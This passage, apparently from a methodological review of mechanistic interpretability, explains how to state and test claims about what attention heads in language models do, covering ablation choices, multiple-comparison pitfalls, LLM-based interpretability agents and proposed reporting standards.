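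All six ablations mainly reduced the number of attacks detected, whichever prompts Bouger and colleagues used to choose the heads. Removing almost any heads from this classifier might have that effect. They did not ablate random heads for comparison or say what they replaced the heads' outputs with, so we can't tell from this test how much of the damage is specific to the heads they chose.

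## How to report what a head does

"Head 9.9 is a Name Mover" could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the head attends to the correct name, that its output directly favours that name, that the model's answer depends on the head, or that moving names is the head's general role.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the IOI work found for the three Name Movers |
|---|---|---|
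| The head attends to X | Attention weights at a stated position, over stated texts | An average weight of 0.59 on the correct name |
| It writes Y | DLA after subtracting the head's average output, or a test of what it writes for many different tokens | A copy score above 95% |
| The output depends on it in this setting | Ablation or patching with a stated substitute | A 5% fall in logit difference when all three are ablated |
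| This is its role in general | Its behaviour on varied text, including text where the description predicts that it does nothing | IOI sentences alone cannot establish this |

Researchers often word a claim more strongly than their method supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared the evidence behind each claim with the evidence its wording implies, using three levels. The lowest is that A is associated with B, the next is that changing A changes B, and the highest is that B would have been different on this particular input if A had been different. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording implied a higher level than the method reached. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The claim "this head performs X" is two levels above the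 evidence an attention map provides.

These percentages are rough. Language models classified the claims, and when seven of them applied the same rules, the share they rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. The rules are also inconsistent, since the codebook puts "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts "X encodes Y" at the lowest.

Joshi and colleagues also assign the highest level to the claim that a component was necessary on a particular input, and they think ablation cannot establish claims at that level. This seems too strict for an attention head, because a researcher can rerun the same input with the head ablated and see whether the answer changes. But this test cannot show that no other head could do the same job, or that the result holds on other text.

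### Why a general role is the hardest to establish

A head may do other things on text the researcher never tested. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to re-examine two heads that earlier work had studied on narrow tasks.

One head measures line width. It attends from a line break to the previous one and, with help from heads in the layer before, computes the line's length in characters. On varied text, Luger and colleagues found that it also links the parts of words and years that the tokenizer splits. In "interpretability" it attends from "ability" to "interpret", and in "1776" from "776" to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. They treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because a visible difference between activations may not affect the attention score.

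The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way. The attention patterns and feature attributions suggested that the head links "1" to any three-digit ending. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the limit, and it might differ in another prompt. An attribution explains only the example it was calculated on, so a researcher has to vary the input over its whole range to find where a behaviour stops.

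The other head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues also examined it on a function that classifies sentiment and on a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seemed to find content the model had marked as relevant and copy it when the model was about to repeat it. Choosing an answer is one instance of this. The weights fit this broader description, because features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly unrelated in the residual stream but point in similar directions once the head turns them into keys.

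Luger and colleagues think this head has a single role but are not fully convinced. They looked at only a few examples, and their description is too vague to test on the others. Their evidence for both heads also comes from attention patterns and attributions, so it doesn't show that the model needs the line-width head to process split years.

Causal evidence from one task can also leave a head's role uncertain. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as it added and subtracted clock times. Zero-ablating five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, but by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the normal output of head 0.0, the most important of the five, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. The type of task could also be decoded from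 the selected heads' outputs.

The output of head 0.0 seems to carry general context rather than a specific instruction to add. To test whether the head specifies the operation, Quirke moved its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. The equivalent rise was slightly larger, at 1.338, in a control where both prompts used the same operation.

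The repair result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because restoring what an ablation removed is bound to undo the damage somewhere. The result mainly shows at which tokens the head's output matters. The failed transfer is also limited evidence, because Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and checks of whether the method can detect a transferable signal succeeded only in different settings.

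Head 23.12 in the same model shows why the choice of control tasks matters. In the initial comparison, ablating it harmed arithmetic much more than the other tasks, but a wider set of controls showed that the damage was not specific to arithmetic.

### What to state

A description of a head should come with seven pieces of information.

- The data, and how the researchers chose it. Prompts written to produce an effect show that it can happen but not how often it does.
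- The metric. A patch can nearly halve the logit difference but rarely change the prediction, as in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP.
- The type of ablation and its reference set. If the reference set preserves the information that a head supplies, the head can seem useless.
- Whether the effect is direct or total. The S-Inhibition Heads have a small direct effect and a large total effect.
- The spread across prompts. An average effect of 0.3 could mean 0.3 on every prompt, or 3 on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest.
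- The number of heads searched. The more heads a researcher tests, the more will seem important by chance.
- Any measurements that disagreed. A reader who knows only the Name Movers' direct effects would not expect ablating them to matter so little.

Searching many heads produces false positives, a problem long known in statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. If 5% of irrelevant heads pass a test by chance, a search through GPT-2 small's 144 heads will return about seven even if none matters, and a search through a model with 1,024 heads will return about 51.

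The largest effect found in a search is likely to be an overestimate. If none of a model's 144 heads has any effect and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest measured effect will typically be around 0.26. Measuring the selected head again on new prompts removes this bias.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a model with random weights. In its demonstration, an untrained BERT's activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. The paper calls this comparison a low bar. A finding that passes depends on what the model learned, but its description could still be wrong.

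### Two overclaims rewritten

"L0H2 promotes 'bottom'" suggests that the head helps the model choose "bottom" because of what the prompt says. The evidence supports a narrower statement:

> On the cupboard prompt, L0H2's direct output in GELU-4L favours "bottom" over "top", and by almost the same amount when the head receives unrelated text. On samples of training data, later heads remove a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. The effect of ablating L0H2 on the answer is unknown.

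"10.7 harms the model" generalises from IOI, where the word that the head suppresses is always correct. A better version gives both settings:

> On IOI sentences, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the correct name's logit, and patching its direct route to the logits raises the logit difference. On ordinary text, mean-ablating its direct route raises the average loss by 0.0102, so the head improves predictions on average.

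The table gives the details to attach to each statement.

| Item | L0H2 | Head 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Four prompts written to suit the head, and 300 random samples of training data | IOI sentences, and text similar to GPT-2's training data |
| Metric | Logit of "bottom" minus logit of "top" (1.07 for the whole model) | Logit difference on IOI, loss on ordinary text |
| Ablation | None of L0H2 itself | Outputs from sentences with random names on IOI, mean ablation on ordinary text |
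| Direct or total | Direct only | Loss rises by 0.0102 through the direct route and 0.0016 through indirect ones |
| Spread | Later heads remove less than 70% of the output in a quarter of cases and more than 113% in another quarter | 5% of tokens account for half of the head's total reduction in loss |
| Search | 32 heads in the model, and four tokens picked to match this head's output | 144 heads in the model |
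| Disagreement | The erasing heads' response to L0H2 has a DLA of about −0.61 times L0H2's own | The head attends like a Name Mover but has the opposite direct effect |

Neither statement is a claim about a general role. A researcher who also reports the share of head 10.7's effect that copy suppression explains should name the metric, because the share depends heavily on it.

### Checking a description against the published one

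In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found several problems with checking a language model's description of a head against the published one. They built an agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that runs its own experiments on the heads and MLPs of a known circuit and describes what each one does. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched these descriptions to those that human researchers had published for six tasks.

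The agent's descriptions often matched, but a simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about as well. The comparison covers only the final description, so it doesn't measure the agent's testing of its hypotheses on new prompts.

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed the groups of heads and their functions. Its mistakes included listing head 1.4, which is not among Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, and putting head 2.2 in two groups. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit, so neither model was independent of the published answer. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because during the experiments Claude did not mention recognising the task and mostly avoided the original terms.

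Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results into the agent's experimental results to test how much it relied on memory. Accuracy on IOI changed little until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, then fell substantially. An agent that only recited from memory would not have been affected, so memory can't be the whole explanation. But the model may have used the results to choose between roles it already remembered.

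The published description can also be wrong. Tigges and colleagues described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 examples of varied text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That doesn't rule out that role on the IOI task, but it makes "previous-token head" misleading as a general label.

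Agreement with the literature is weak evidence that a description is correct if the model could have read that literature, and disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the description is wrong. A better check is to use the description to make predictions about new text and count how often they hold, as in the test of head 2.6.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers swap the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately. They then score how much more interchangeable heads are within a group than between groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The score can support a claim that two heads share a role, but it doesn't identify the role.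 Two heads that share a role can still fail the swap test if they are in different layers, because they read different inputs.

Researchers can keep agents from answering from memory by testing them on circuits whose roles are known in advance but not widely published. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. They left out IOI because the agents might remember it. Agents based on four language models chose the right one of five role labels for 67% to 79% of components. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The agents' written descriptions scored lower, from 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

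The stronger agents usually formed hypotheses that fit their observations, but often failed when they tried to test them. Their plans were incomplete, their code didn't run, or they left hypotheses unresolved. The results are weaker evidence about attention heads than about MLPs, because MLPs make up 120 of the 163 components. Models trained to follow programs may also be easier to describe than ordinary language models.

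### Proposed standards and objections to them

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and which method supports it. It proposes that they then list their assumptions in the paper, explain how to test each one, and discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

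One such assumption is that patching doesn't activate a parallel route. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI paper contradict this, but Lin and Liu instead criticise the paper for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' work on parallel routes, which appeared a year after it.

Their evidence that the field needs this rule is partly weak. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on assumptions, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. An audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included a search of the main text, which also found no such section.

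Joshi and colleagues' checklist covers what authors measured, what kind of evidence it provides, which alternatives remain, where the claim applies and what they varied to test robustness. It does not cover how many components they searched. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform for replications, negative results and criticism, which the field could use to develop guidelines. The paper cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their methods.

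Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, which answers the possible objection that standards are premature or discourage exploration. Lin and Liu's rule applies only to papers that use causal language. This limits the burden, but authors can avoid the rule by rewording their claims. Checklists can also give a false sense of rigour. An author can write "we used mean ablation" without considering what the reference set preserves, so an entry helps only if it is specific enough to change how a reader interprets the result.

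Another objection is that useful results are enough. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one test may not carry over to new conditions. How much this matters depends on the claim, since you can safely delete a head without knowing its role.

Compute is a more serious objection to some standards than to others. Ablating one head with three substitutes on 1,000 prompts takes 3,000 extra runs, which is manageable for a small model. Doing the same for every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes about three million, before testing any combinations. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing requires too much compute to be practical for the largest models. But most of the items above only require researchers to write down choices they have already made.

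No standard can supply the correct answer for a naturally trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that there may not be a single correct answer, because networks often contain several routes that can each produce the same behaviour. Two incompatible descriptions could then pass the same tests. More targeted interventions can rule out some descriptions, but without a known correct answer, researchers can't tell when only the right one is left.
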